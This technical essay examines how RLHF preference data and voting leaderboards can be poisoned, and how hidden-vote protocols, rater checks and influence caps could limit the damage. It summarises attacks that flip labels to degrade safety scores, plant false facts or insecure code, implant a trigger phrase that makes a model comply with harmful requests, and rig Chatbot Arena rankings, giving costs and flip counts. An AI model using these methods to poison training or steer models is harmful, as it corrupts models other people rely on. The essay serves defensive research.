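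A still wins 54 to 46, but the reward model's best-fitting score gap under Bradley–Terry falls from log(60/40), or 0.41, to log(54/46), or 0.16.

To overturn the result, the attackers need more people. If a share a of honest raters prefers A, and the dishonest raters come from both camps in proportion, B wins once their share of all raters exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1}{2a}$$

Close comparisons are easy to overturn. To cancel A's majority, malicious raters voting against A must make up 37.5% of all raters when 80% of honest raters prefer A, 16.7% when 60% do, and only 3.8% when 52% do.

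With one rater per comparison, the limit of one vote per rater still holds, but that vote determines the result. A dishonest rater therefore decides every comparison the labelling firm assigns to them. The 115 raters of the HH dataset judged an average of about 1,470 comparisons each, so one of them could decide 0.9% of the dataset. A developer should limit how many votes dishonest raters can cast, as well as the number of such raters.

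Collecting more votes per comparison reduces honest errors much more than it reduces the effect of dishonest raters. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer A, and 5% of all raters are dishonest and always choose B. With one vote per comparison, B wins 24% of the time instead of 20%. With five votes and majority rule, B wins 9.3% of the time instead of 5.8%. The dishonest raters therefore still add 3.5 percentage points, down from 4. The main benefit of the extra votes is that no rater can decide a comparison alone.

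### Attacks that flip existing labels

In a label-flipping attack, a rater reports the opposite of their real preference on some of the comparisons the developer supplies. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises two early studies from 2024. In RankPoison, a malicious rater flipped selected labels to make a model's answers longer, with little harm to its other behaviour. PoisonBench tested many models and found that even small amounts of poisoned preference data had an effect.

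Kusaka and colleagues asked how few labels such an attacker needs to flip. Different sets of votes can give a linear reward model the same weighted sum, so an attacker can search for the set that reaches the desired sum with the fewest changes. Their method first allows each label to change by a fraction, which makes the search a convex optimization problem that standard software can solve. It then rounds the result to whole flips.

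They started from the 2024 attack on answer length, which flipped 5% of the labels (8,040 in HH). With their method, the attacker needed 20 to 30% fewer flips, depending on the language model. The original attack made Llama-2-7B's answers 108% longer, and about 5,640 flips still made them 87% longer. Using fewer flips weakened the attack more on Phi-3.5-mini, where the increase in length fell from 55% to 27%.

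The saving was smaller, at 8 to 13%, on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, and there was none on a dataset of 3,820. The smaller dataset has fewer comparisons than the models have features, so the weighted sum normally determines every label and leaves the attacker no lower-cost alternative. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, with a fixed embedding, adding features never lowers the minimum cost of reaching a given target.

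Their attacker sees every honest label and can flip any of them. With secret-shared votes, a dishonest rater would have to guess the honest labels, perhaps using another reward model. Hiding the votes gives some protection against this attack, but the validity check adds none, because every flipped vote is well-formed.

It also matters which labels the attacker flips. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They identified 32 internal features associated with safe or harmful content and used them to find the comparisons where the preferred response was most clearly safer. Flipping those labels did far more damage than flipping the same number at random. The table shows the one-billion-parameter model's scores on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Without any flips, it scored 92.3.

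| Labels flipped | Random choice | Choice by safety features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 |

Under the targeted attack, the model's score for ordinary chat stayed between 87.7 and 91.3, compared with 89.4 before, so a developer who tested only general quality would not have noticed the attack. The three-billion-parameter model was slightly more robust, but its safety score still fell from 94.9 to 84.2 when 1% of the labels were flipped.

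One percent of this dataset is about 1,020 labels, fewer than an average HH rater provided, but the attacker needs 1,020 specific ones. If the labelling firm assigns comparisons at random, a rater who judges 1% of the dataset will see only about ten of them. Random assignment is therefore a useful defence, whether or not the votes are hidden, but a website that lets raters pick their own tasks loses it.

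### Attacks by users who write the prompts

When chatbot users act as raters, they usually write the prompts too, so an attacker can create comparisons and then vote on them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who gets a model to produce a false statement some of the time, upvotes that statement, and downvotes the true alternative. The user never directly edits the model's answers or the training data.

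The main experiments used a model with seven billion parameters and 2,000 feedback examples, 200 of which came from the attacker. After training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. When Hillel and colleagues asked the model to write code, 60% of its answers disabled a standard security check. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

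Adding honest feedback did not weaken the attack much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while honest feedback on other topics does little to counteract them.

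The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It did not repeat the false facts at the usual doses, and it repeated them in only 16% of its answers even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. The insecure code was an exception, perhaps because the model already knew how to write it. The multiple-choice effect was also far smaller, at 11%, with direct preference optimization than with the main training method, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. Larger commercial models may have safeguards that these experiments did not include.

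In a secret-sharing system, each of these upvotes is a valid bit. The user is also the only person who votes on that prompt, so no honest votes can outweigh the dishonest one.

An attacker who can influence prompts might also combine poisoned votes with other poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models comply with harmful requests whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. They poisoned both the preference labels and the data for the fine-tuning stage before RLHF, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers.

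Flipping 5% of the reward model's labels, all on prompts containing the phrase, had almost no effect by itself. Poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests worked more than 90% of the time at first, but RLHF with honest labels then suppressed the behaviour. When Sanderson and colleagues did both, the behaviour survived in the larger models but not in one with 1.7 billion parameters. A developer who tested only the reward-model stage would have wrongly concluded that flipping 5% of the labels is harmless.

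Direct preference optimization was easier to attack. Flipping 1.5% of the labels made the smallest model comply 92.8% of the time, and flipping 2% made it comply every time. When some of the fine-tuning data was also poisoned, flipping 1% was enough to reach 100%. But a rater who judges the developer's own prompts could not carry out this attack, because the phrase has to appear in the prompts.

### Rigging public leaderboards

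Valid votes can also distort results when every candidate has thousands of votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry scores. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker can recognise a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy, then vote for it whenever it appears.

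The researchers tested this in a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes. Among the top five models, six of the eight possible moves by one place took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes, and the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. Low-ranked models usually had fewer votes and were easier to move; raising one by four places took 381 votes. Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempts when the study appeared.

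An attacker can change the chosen model's rank without waiting for that model to appear. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that all the scores are fitted together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the chosen model's rank. For example, a vote against the model ranked just above the chosen model lowers that model's score.

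In their simulation, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places on average when the attacker used every vote in this way. When the attacker used only comparisons that included the model, it rose about four. It rose five or six places even when it never appeared in the new comparisons.

The same holds for a reward model, because the responses it scores share features. A vote for a humorous answer in one comparison raises the scores of humorous answers to other prompts too. An attacker can therefore work towards a goal without judging the prompts that matter most, although the effect on any one prompt may be small.

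Min and colleagues also tested a filter that dropped any vote against a model if past results gave that model more than a 70% chance of winning. The attackers still gained six or seven places. For preference votes, such a filter would also remove many honest minority opinions, and the servers would have to apply it to votes they cannot see.

### Repeat votes and fake accounts

A rule of one vote per account lets a person with fifty accounts vote fifty times. The influence limit still holds, but f now counts accounts instead of people, so the developer has to make extra accounts hard to get.

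In the leaderboard study, the attacker pays a one-off cost of about $440 to learn to recognise the chosen model, and also pays for each account and each action. If the attack takes N actions and each account allows at most m, the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up. Without defences, the one-off cost is nearly the whole cost, because one account is enough and voting is free.

In the simulation, an attacker needed only 696 votes to move the second-ranked model to first place, but had to submit 45,000 prompts to cast them, because most comparisons did not include the model. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the attacker would need 450 accounts. Requiring a login linked to a phone number would make each account more expensive, and most honest users already have such a login. Ignoring repeated prompts would force the attacker to prepare new ones, at an estimated $2.20 each, or $99,000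 for all 45,000.

None of this stops an attacker who hires real people to vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concludes that preventing attacks by someone with enough money is almost impossible, and that defences can only make them more expensive. Unlike a chatbot with free accounts, a labelling firm can check raters' identity documents and needs their bank details to pay them, which gives it an advantage against such attacks.

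Accounts let the servers see who voted on which comparison, but not how they voted. One-time tokens can enforce the same limit without revealing names. The labelling firm checks each rater's identity, then signs one token for each comparison it assigns to the rater. The rater attaches the token to the vote, and the servers accept each token only once.

With an ordinary signature, the firm could recognise its tokens later and link them to people. A blind signature, which David Chaum proposed in 1982, prevents this. Suppose the firm works modulo 33, with a public exponent of 3 and a secret exponent of 7. To get the token 5 signed, the rater's device picks a random number, 2, and sends the firm 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. The firm raises this to the power of 7, modulo 33, and returns the result, 28. The device divides by 2 to get the signature, 14.

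Anyone can check the signature by computing 14³ = 2,744, which is 5 modulo 33. The firm has seen only 7 and 28, which fit other tokens equally well with a different random number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and hash the token first, so that nobody can construct a valid signature by working backwards from a random number.

The firm can't read a token while signing it, so it can't check which comparison the token is for. It would need a separate signing key for each comparison to stop a rater with 67 tokens from using them all on the same comparison.

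Tokens prove that a vote came from somebody the firm approved, but raters can sell them, and a dishonest firm can sign extra ones for itself. The servers could notice the extra tokens if a comparison received more votes than it had assigned raters. Tokens also make it harder to spot a bad rater, because nobody can tell which votes came from the same person. If each comparison has only one rater, a token only confirms that the right person decided it.

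### Can training allow for a limited number of bad votes?

A more modest argument for the check is that it makes other defences possible. No training method can cope with votes of unlimited size, but once the servers have removed malformed votes, the developer can plan for a limited number of wrong labels.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives this argument a mathematical basis. It studies direct preference optimization for a simplified language model that is linear in a fixed set of features. In this model, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a vector that does not depend on the current parameters. If each response's feature vector has length at most 1, the shift has length at most 2β, where β is a constant the developer chooses. A similar rule holds for reward models with linear scores.

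Training ends where the gradient is zero. To make it end at a particular target, the attacker's flips must add up to a vector that cancels g, the gradient that the honest votes produce at the target. This takes at least |g|/(2β) flips. Yang and colleagues also prove that no K flips can reach the target exactly if

$$|g|^2 > B^2\left(K + \mu K(K-1)\right)$$

where B is the length of the largest shift, and μ measures how closely any two shifts line up, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel.

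Suppose g is 50 times as long as the largest shift. The formula then guarantees that the attacker needs at least 50 flips if all the shifts are parallel, 154 if μ is 0.1, and 2,500 if all the shifts are at right angles to one another. Without the check, these guarantees would not hold, because a single malformed vote worth 50 could push as far in its own direction as 50 flips.

In practice, the guarantee may be weak. μ depends on the most similar pair, so two nearly identical comparisons are enough to bring it close to 1. The fixed shift is also specific to linear models. When the developer trains a whole network, the effect of a flip generally changes as the parameters change.

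Yang and colleagues tested their attacks on real preference data, using targets they had built from label flips they chose themselves. In one test with 50 comparisons, they chose seven labels to flip and computed the resulting target, and both of their search methods found the seven labels. This confirms that an attacker can find a small set of flips when one exists, but it doesn't show how many flips it takes to make a large language model behave badly.

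With several votes per comparison, the developer can use the limit on each vote's influence to decide which results are too close to trust, and ignore them. If at most f votes are dishonest, a lead of more than 2f votes is safe, because changing f votes reduces the lead by at most 2f. With five raters, of whom at most one is dishonest, a result of 4 to 1 is safe and a result of 3 to 2 is not.

If each rater has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular answer, about 74% of comparisons will end 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. The developer could train only on these. With random assignment and 5% dishonest raters, only about 2.3% of comparisons would have more than one dishonest vote.

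This works with hidden votes because it needs only the totals, but it conflicts with privacy because unanimous results, which are the safest from poisoning, also reveal every vote. No result is safe when each comparison has only one rater.

**Correcting for random mistakes.** If raters choose the wrong answer at random with a known probability q, the developer can correct a weighted sum without seeing any votes. In the earlier notation, where x_i is the difference in features and T is the sum over the votes for B, the corrected sum is

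$$\frac{T - q\sum_i x_i}{1 - 2q}$$

As with randomised response, the correction magnifies dishonest votes too, by 11% at q = 5%. Attackers don't make mistakes at random, so a method that works well for careless raters may not protect against dishonest ones at all.

Shi and colleagues found the same difference. Random flips of up to 5% hardly affected the safety score, even without a correction, though at 5% they lowered the smaller model's chat score from 89.4 to 84.1. Far fewer targeted flips reduced safety much more.

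**Removing suspect labels.** Shi and colleagues also used their safety features to clean data, dropping the comparisons in which the preferred response looked least safe relative to the rejected one. Removing 4% of the dataset this way raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 and 94.3.

These gains are small and come from data that nobody had deliberately poisoned, so the experiment doesn't show whether cleaning would undo a targeted attack. According to Kusaka and colleagues, earlier studies found that existing defences gave only limited protection against label flipping. Cleaning also requires the developer to know which response each rater preferred. With hidden votes, the developer can compute how much two responses differ in safety but can't see which one the rater chose.

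The dilution test by Hillel and colleagues suggests that a developer should limit the number of bad votes as well as their share. In their experiment, 100 poisoned examples were enough to have a large effect on multiple-choice answers, so a limit of 100 votes per user would not have prevented the attack. A much lower limit would be easy to impose on chatbot users. It could restrict ordinary paid raters, though, since the median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, and recruiting and training more of them would be expensive.

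It might be cheaper to protect the comparisons where a flipped label would do the most harm. The developer can look for these without seeing any votes, for example with safety features learned from a public dataset. Its own staff could then label the most sensitive 1%, or each could go to nine raters instead of one, which would add 8% to the total number of votes. An attacker could respond by targeting the next most sensitive comparisons, so the developer would first have to test how quickly the harm from flipped labels falls as comparisons get less sensitive.

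## Finding bad raters whose votes are hidden

Capping each rater's influence limits the damage a bad rater can do, but labelling projects normally also try to find bad raters and discard their work. They mix in questions with known answers, compare each rater with others who judged the same items, or fit a statistical model that estimates each rater's accuracy. All of these methods require votes linked to individual raters, so a developer who receives only totals cannot tell whether one rater clicked at random.

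The servers know which account sent each share, so they can compute on one rater's hidden votes and publish a verdict on the rater without opening the votes. Anonymous one-time tokens would prevent this unless all of a rater's tokens carried the same pseudonym. Nobody appears to have built such a check for preference votes, but researchers have built similar systems for other crowdsourced labels, and the simplest version needs only addition.

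### Questions with known answers

Researchers call a question with a known answer a gold question. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes gold questions as a fundamental and widely used form of quality control. For preference votes, a gold question might pair a correct calculation with a wrong one, or a sensible answer with a reply to a different prompt.

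To score a rater, each server adds up its shares of the entries for the right options in the test votes. Each hidden entry is 1 if the rater chose the right option and 0 otherwise, so the two servers' sums add up to the rater's score. The table shows ten tests, with arithmetic modulo 101, for a rater who gets the third and eighth wrong.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
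| Hidden entry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Server 1 | 64 | 20 | 45 | 83 | 9 | 71 | 38 | 52 | 97 | 16 | 91 |
| Server 2 | 38 | 82 | 56 | 19 | 93 | 31 | 64 | 49 | 5 | 86 | 18 |

The servers exchange 91 and 18, which add up to 109, or 8 modulo 101. They learn that the rater got eight right, but not which eight. The score is reliable only because the servers have already rejected malformed votes. Without that check, a rater who recognised a single test could earn eight points by putting an 8 in the right place.

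If the pass mark is 8, the servers can also hide the score s and publish only whether the rater passed. They compute

$$(s-8)(s-9)(s-10)$$

which is 0 for a pass and some other number for a fail. This takes two hidden multiplications. A third, by a hidden random number, keeps the result from revealing how badly the rater failed. The servers have to make the Beaver triples for this test themselves. If half of the right answers are A, a rater who always picks A scores exactly 5. The product is then −60, and the rater could cancel it with a false triple that is off by 60.

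Ten tests separate good raters from bad ones only roughly.

| Accuracy on the tests | Chance of at least 8 out of 10 | Chance of at least 15 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 50% (random clicking) | 5% | 2% |

Twenty tests are better, but they would add 30% to a typical rater's 67 comparisons.

A score on real tests reveals little about a rater's opinions, because it mostly measures attention. But a dishonest developer could pass off a question about religion as a test, and the score on that question alone would reveal the rater's vote. The servers should therefore fix the list of tests before voting starts, refuse short lists and publish only one result per rater. An independent operator should read the tests to confirm that each has a right answer.

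*Dragoon* (Lu, Tang and Wang, 2020) uses test questions with known answers to protect workers from clients who reject good work to avoid paying for it. Workers post encrypted answers on a public blockchain, and the client decrypts them. To reject someone's work, the client has to publish that worker's wrong answers to the test questions, with a proof that the decryption is correct. The other answers stay encrypted. Producing the proof takes about 10 milliseconds, compared with two minutes for a general-purpose method. The client can still read every answer, so the system doesn't hide votes from a developer. But secret-sharing servers could settle a pay dispute in a similar way, by opening only the rater's test answers.

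**Recognising the tests.** Good tests are expensive to write, so projects reuse them. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) shows that a group of workers can exploit this by pooling what they see to infer which questions are probably tests. The attack still works when the client randomises the tests or generates them with a program.

Tests are especially easy to spot in RLHF data. When each comparison has one rater, as in HH and PRISM, tests are the only questions that two raters share, so they can identify the tests by comparing the questions they were given. Assigning more raters to each comparison helps only a little. If 100 raters all get the same ten tests and five of them judge each ordinary comparison, a group of ten colluding raters will see each test ten times in total, but each ordinary comparison only 0.5 times on average.

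A rater who recognises the test questions can answer them carefully and vote dishonestly on everything else. A hostile rater with a narrow aim doesn't need to recognise them. For example, someone who wants to weaken a model's safety can vote dishonestly only on safety questions, and tests about arithmetic will not catch that person.

### Agreement with colleagues

Two votes agree if their 1s are in the same place. To test this, the servers multiply the two hidden vectors entry by entry and add up the products, which gives 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. This takes one hidden multiplication per option, or one in total if each vote is a single bit. Comparing each of 67 five-point ratings with the ratings of four colleagues takes 1,340 multiplications. The servers can run them all in one round, with each server sending about 21 kilobytes.

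If the developer already has the totals, the servers can score a rater with less work by treating the majority's choice as the right answer. This takes only addition, as with known-answer questions. In small groups, the score is too high because the rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If four colleagues split evenly, for example, the fifth vote decides the majority and so always agrees with it. If a comparison has only one rater, there are no other votes to compare with.

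Each published result has to cover many comparisons. If the servers published whether two raters agreed on a single two-way comparison, either rater could work out the other's vote. A developer could exploit this by creating fake raters whose votes it knows. Each fake rater's agreement score with a real rater gives the developer one equation about the real rater's votes, and enough equations would reveal every vote.

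A hostile rater has no tests to recognise here, but can guess how the majority will vote and usually vote the same way. Three dishonest votes in 67 lower the rater's agreement with the majority by at most 4.5 percentage points. For an honest rater who agrees 70% of the time, chance alone moves the agreement rate by about 5.6 points, so the three votes would not stand out. Hostile raters who judge the same comparisons can also raise each other's scores.

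### Statistical models of accuracy

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model that estimates the right answers and the raters' accuracy together. It assumes that every question has one true answer. For a question with two options, A and B, each rater has one probability of answering correctly when the true answer is A and another when it is B. With more options, each rater has what *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) calls a confusion matrix, which contains the probability of each reported answer for each true answer. On a seven-option scale, this matrix has 42 free parameters per rater, far too many to estimate from 67 votes.

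The calculation starts from the vote shares, which serve as first guesses at the true answers. It measures each rater against these guesses, gives accurate raters more weight, improves the guesses and repeats until they settle. Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy chooses A and two raters with 60% accuracy choose B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

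so the model is 80% confident in A, although A lost the vote.

The servers have to hide each rater's accuracy as well as the votes, which makes the calculation harder. If they published everyone's accuracy after each round, every step would be a plain weighted sum of shares. But the developer would then see the weighted total of the votes on each question and know the weights, which differ from rater to rater. Five raters can cast two-way votes in only 32 combinations, and usually just one would fit the total.

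*Preserving worker privacy in crowdsourcing* (Kajino, Arai and Kashima, 2014) describes a method that keeps each worker's votes and estimated accuracy on that worker's device. In each round, the client announces its current guesses. Each device then updates its accuracy estimate for its owner and sends an encrypted, weighted vote, and the client can decrypt only the sum of these votes. In a test where 20 workers judged whether smiles in photographs were genuine, the method took about 15 rounds and added 789 milliseconds of computation, not counting the time to send messages. The results were nearly as accurate as without encryption unless the devices rounded their numbers too coarsely.

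The protocol's privacy guarantee is weak, because a vote counts as private unless someone can determine it with certainty. Kajino and colleagues also assume that workers follow the rules. A dishonest worker could claim perfect accuracy or send an enormous number, which has the same effect as an unchecked vote. To exclude bad workers, they suggest that software on each worker's device could report when that worker's accuracy falls below a threshold. This would reveal very little, but a hostile worker could alter the software.

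Workers also have to stay connected for every round. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Multiround Efficient and Secure Truth Discovery in Mobile Crowdsensing Systems* that most private methods of this kind require this.

In *Confidential Truth Finding with Multi-Party Computation (Extended Version)*, Saadeh, Senellart and Bressan (2023) avoid this by having two servers run the whole calculation on shares. Each answer is 1 for yes, 0 for no opinion or −1 for no. The more elaborate of their two methods also estimates how difficult each question is. They tested this method on 830 yes-or-no questions about future events, answered by 471 people. Each round took 52.85 seconds, mostly because the servers had to find the largest and smallest hidden values to rescale the estimates. With a fixed rescaling formula, a round took 0.58 seconds, and the method got 266 questions wrong instead of 269.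 Both servers ran on one computer, so a real network would add delays.

The calculation requires valid answers. To pick out the yes votes, the servers compute (z² + z)/2 for each answer z, which is 1 for a yes and 0 for any other valid answer. A malformed answer of 3 gives 6, so that person would count as six yes votes. The protocol also assumes semi-honest servers. The client learns everyone's trust score along with the answers, and for a question that only a few people answered, it could probably use these to work out who said what. The servers would reveal less if they published only a pass or fail or added noise to the scores.

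Raters could also carry a reputation from one job to the next. In *TD-RCRF* (2026), a system for data from mobile phones, a trusted authority gives each user a reputation value. Before joining a task, the user proves to the two servers that this value is in the required range, without revealing it. The authority knows everyone's reputation, so for RLHF it would have to be independent of the developer.

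Accuracy models can also make a clever attacker more powerful. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues) presents an attack on the Dawid–Skene model that does as much damage as possible while hiding the attackers' behaviour. In the example above, a hostile rater who had earned a 90% accuracy estimate with honest work could outvote two ordinary colleagues, but would have lost under simple majority rule.

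### Removing sincere minorities

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each question has a true answer, but many preference questions don't. Kajino and colleagues acknowledge that, in a questionnaire, a worker's "ability" can be read as their importance for estimating the majority opinion. A rater with an unusual opinion then looks the same as one who isn't paying attention.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters always prefer the more secular answer and 30 always prefer the more traditional one. A rater in the majority agrees with 70% of the others, and a rater in the minority with 29%. If the servers remove everyone below 50%, the result changes from 70–30 to 70–0. Somebody who could read the votes might notice that the removed raters had a consistent point of view, but if the votes are hidden, the developer would see only that 30 raters had failed a quality check.

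One option is to judge raters only on test questions that honest people of all opinions would answer the same way. The servers can publish pass rates by country or another known group. If 95% of raters pass in one country and 70% in another, the test questions are probably flawed. Such tests protect minorities better than agreement scores do, but hostile raters can pass them and go undetected.

Another option is to publish separate totals for the removed votes. If the 30 removed raters had clicked at random, most comparisons would split close to 15–15, whereas a sincere minority would produce lopsided results. The servers would need to add noise to the totals so that a unanimous result didn't reveal how each rater voted. An organised attack would also look lopsided, so the totals cannot separate hostile raters from sincere ones. But the developer could at least see from lopsided totals that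 it was removing a point of view and not just careless work.

The servers could also ask some questions twice to check whether raters agree with themselves. This doesn't penalise unusual opinions, but it needs a lot of data. To distinguish the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* from random clicking, with a 5% error rate in each direction, the servers would need about 80 repeated questions per rater, more than a typical rater answers in total. People are probably more consistent on less personal tasks, so fewer repeats would be enough there.

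Defenders of hidden voting can also point out that readable votes don't guarantee fair treatment. NVIDIA's cleaning procedure dropped the votes that agreed least with the others, even though staff could read them all. But when votes are readable, somebody can correct the mistake later. Servers could keep some of this advantage for hidden votes by storing the shares of removed votes, so that they can count them later under a different rule.

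### Federated preference training

In federated learning, a server sends a model to clients. Each client trains it on local data and sends back only the changes, called an update, and the server averages the updates. For preference data, the labels never leave the client's device, but the device has to run a language model.

Averaging can also suppress minority preferences. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, split the HH data between clients who cared only about helpfulness and others who cared only about harmlessness. Their method learns a short preference vector for each client and adapts the model to it. With eight helpfulness clients and two harmlessness clients, its answers beat an untrained model's on harmlessness 87% of the time, compared with 70% for FedBiscuit, which trains one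 shared model. With the proportions reversed, it won 65% of comparisons on helpfulness, compared with 44% for FedBiscuit.

The labels stay on the device, but each client sends the server a 256-byte vector summarizing its preferences. The server uses these vectors to sort clients into clusters and passes them on to other clients. In the experiments, the vectors clearly separated the two kinds of client, so the server learned what hidden voting should protect.

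A personalised model may not require this sorting. *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026) compared one shared reward model with several models for different clusters of clients. The shared model was the better starting point when clients could then do enough training themselves, even when the clusters differed in size.

Other systems collect opinions from whole groups. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country in an international survey as one client. Each country's own preference model scores the language model's answers, and the server combines the scores. The researchers found that giving more weight to poorly served countries made the results fairer while keeping overall alignment competitive. In a later version, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026),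 this weighting improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with plain averaging.

Secret-sharing servers could supply the group totals for such a method if the groups were large enough. But a group that scores its own answers could cheat by giving nearly all of them low scores. The formula in *APPA* gives a group with an average past reward of 0.5 a coefficient 20 times as large as that of a group with 0.8, whether or not its low scores are sincere.

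### Why a size limit is weaker than a list of allowed votes

A vote has only a few allowed values, but an update can have millions of entries, and almost any combination might come from honest data. Servers therefore limit the update's size. *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which two servers use shares of the update to check a limit on the sum of its squared entries and a limit on each entry. The limit on each entry is necessary because sums can wrap around in modular arithmetic. Modulo 101, for example, the squares of 10 and 1 add up to 0, so the vector (10, 1) would appear to have length 0.

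The servers can set the limit using the clients' own updates and keep it hidden, so attackers can't aim just below it. They then add up the accepted updates without learning which ones they rejected. Authentication tags expose a server that changes the numbers. When servers and clients don't collude, the system takes 25 to 79% longer than Elsa, an earlier two-server system that gives less protection against dishonest servers.

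With a two-way vote on a frozen embedding, a rater can only add the comparison's fixed feature vector or add nothing. A size limit on a federated client's update still lets the client choose the direction, so it can put the whole permitted length into the one change it wants. Suppose 999 honest clients send updates of length 1 in random directions, in a space with a million dimensions. Together they typically move the model by only about 0.03 in any given direction, while a single attacker can move it by 1. Real updates are not random, but on rare prompts that few honest clients have seen, they may counteract the attacker's update just as little.

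Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They cite earlier studies in which attackers made a model misbehave on unusual inputs despite size limits and kept the effect going by repeatedly sending weaker updates.

Attacks that are easier to notice seem to need more malicious clients. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients in federated instruction tuning tried to make a shared model refuse questions about a chosen topic. When they made up 10% of all clients, the model refused fewer than 10% of those questions. The refusal rate rose as their share grew towards 20%, but the model also became less helpful and less safe overall, which a developer might notice.
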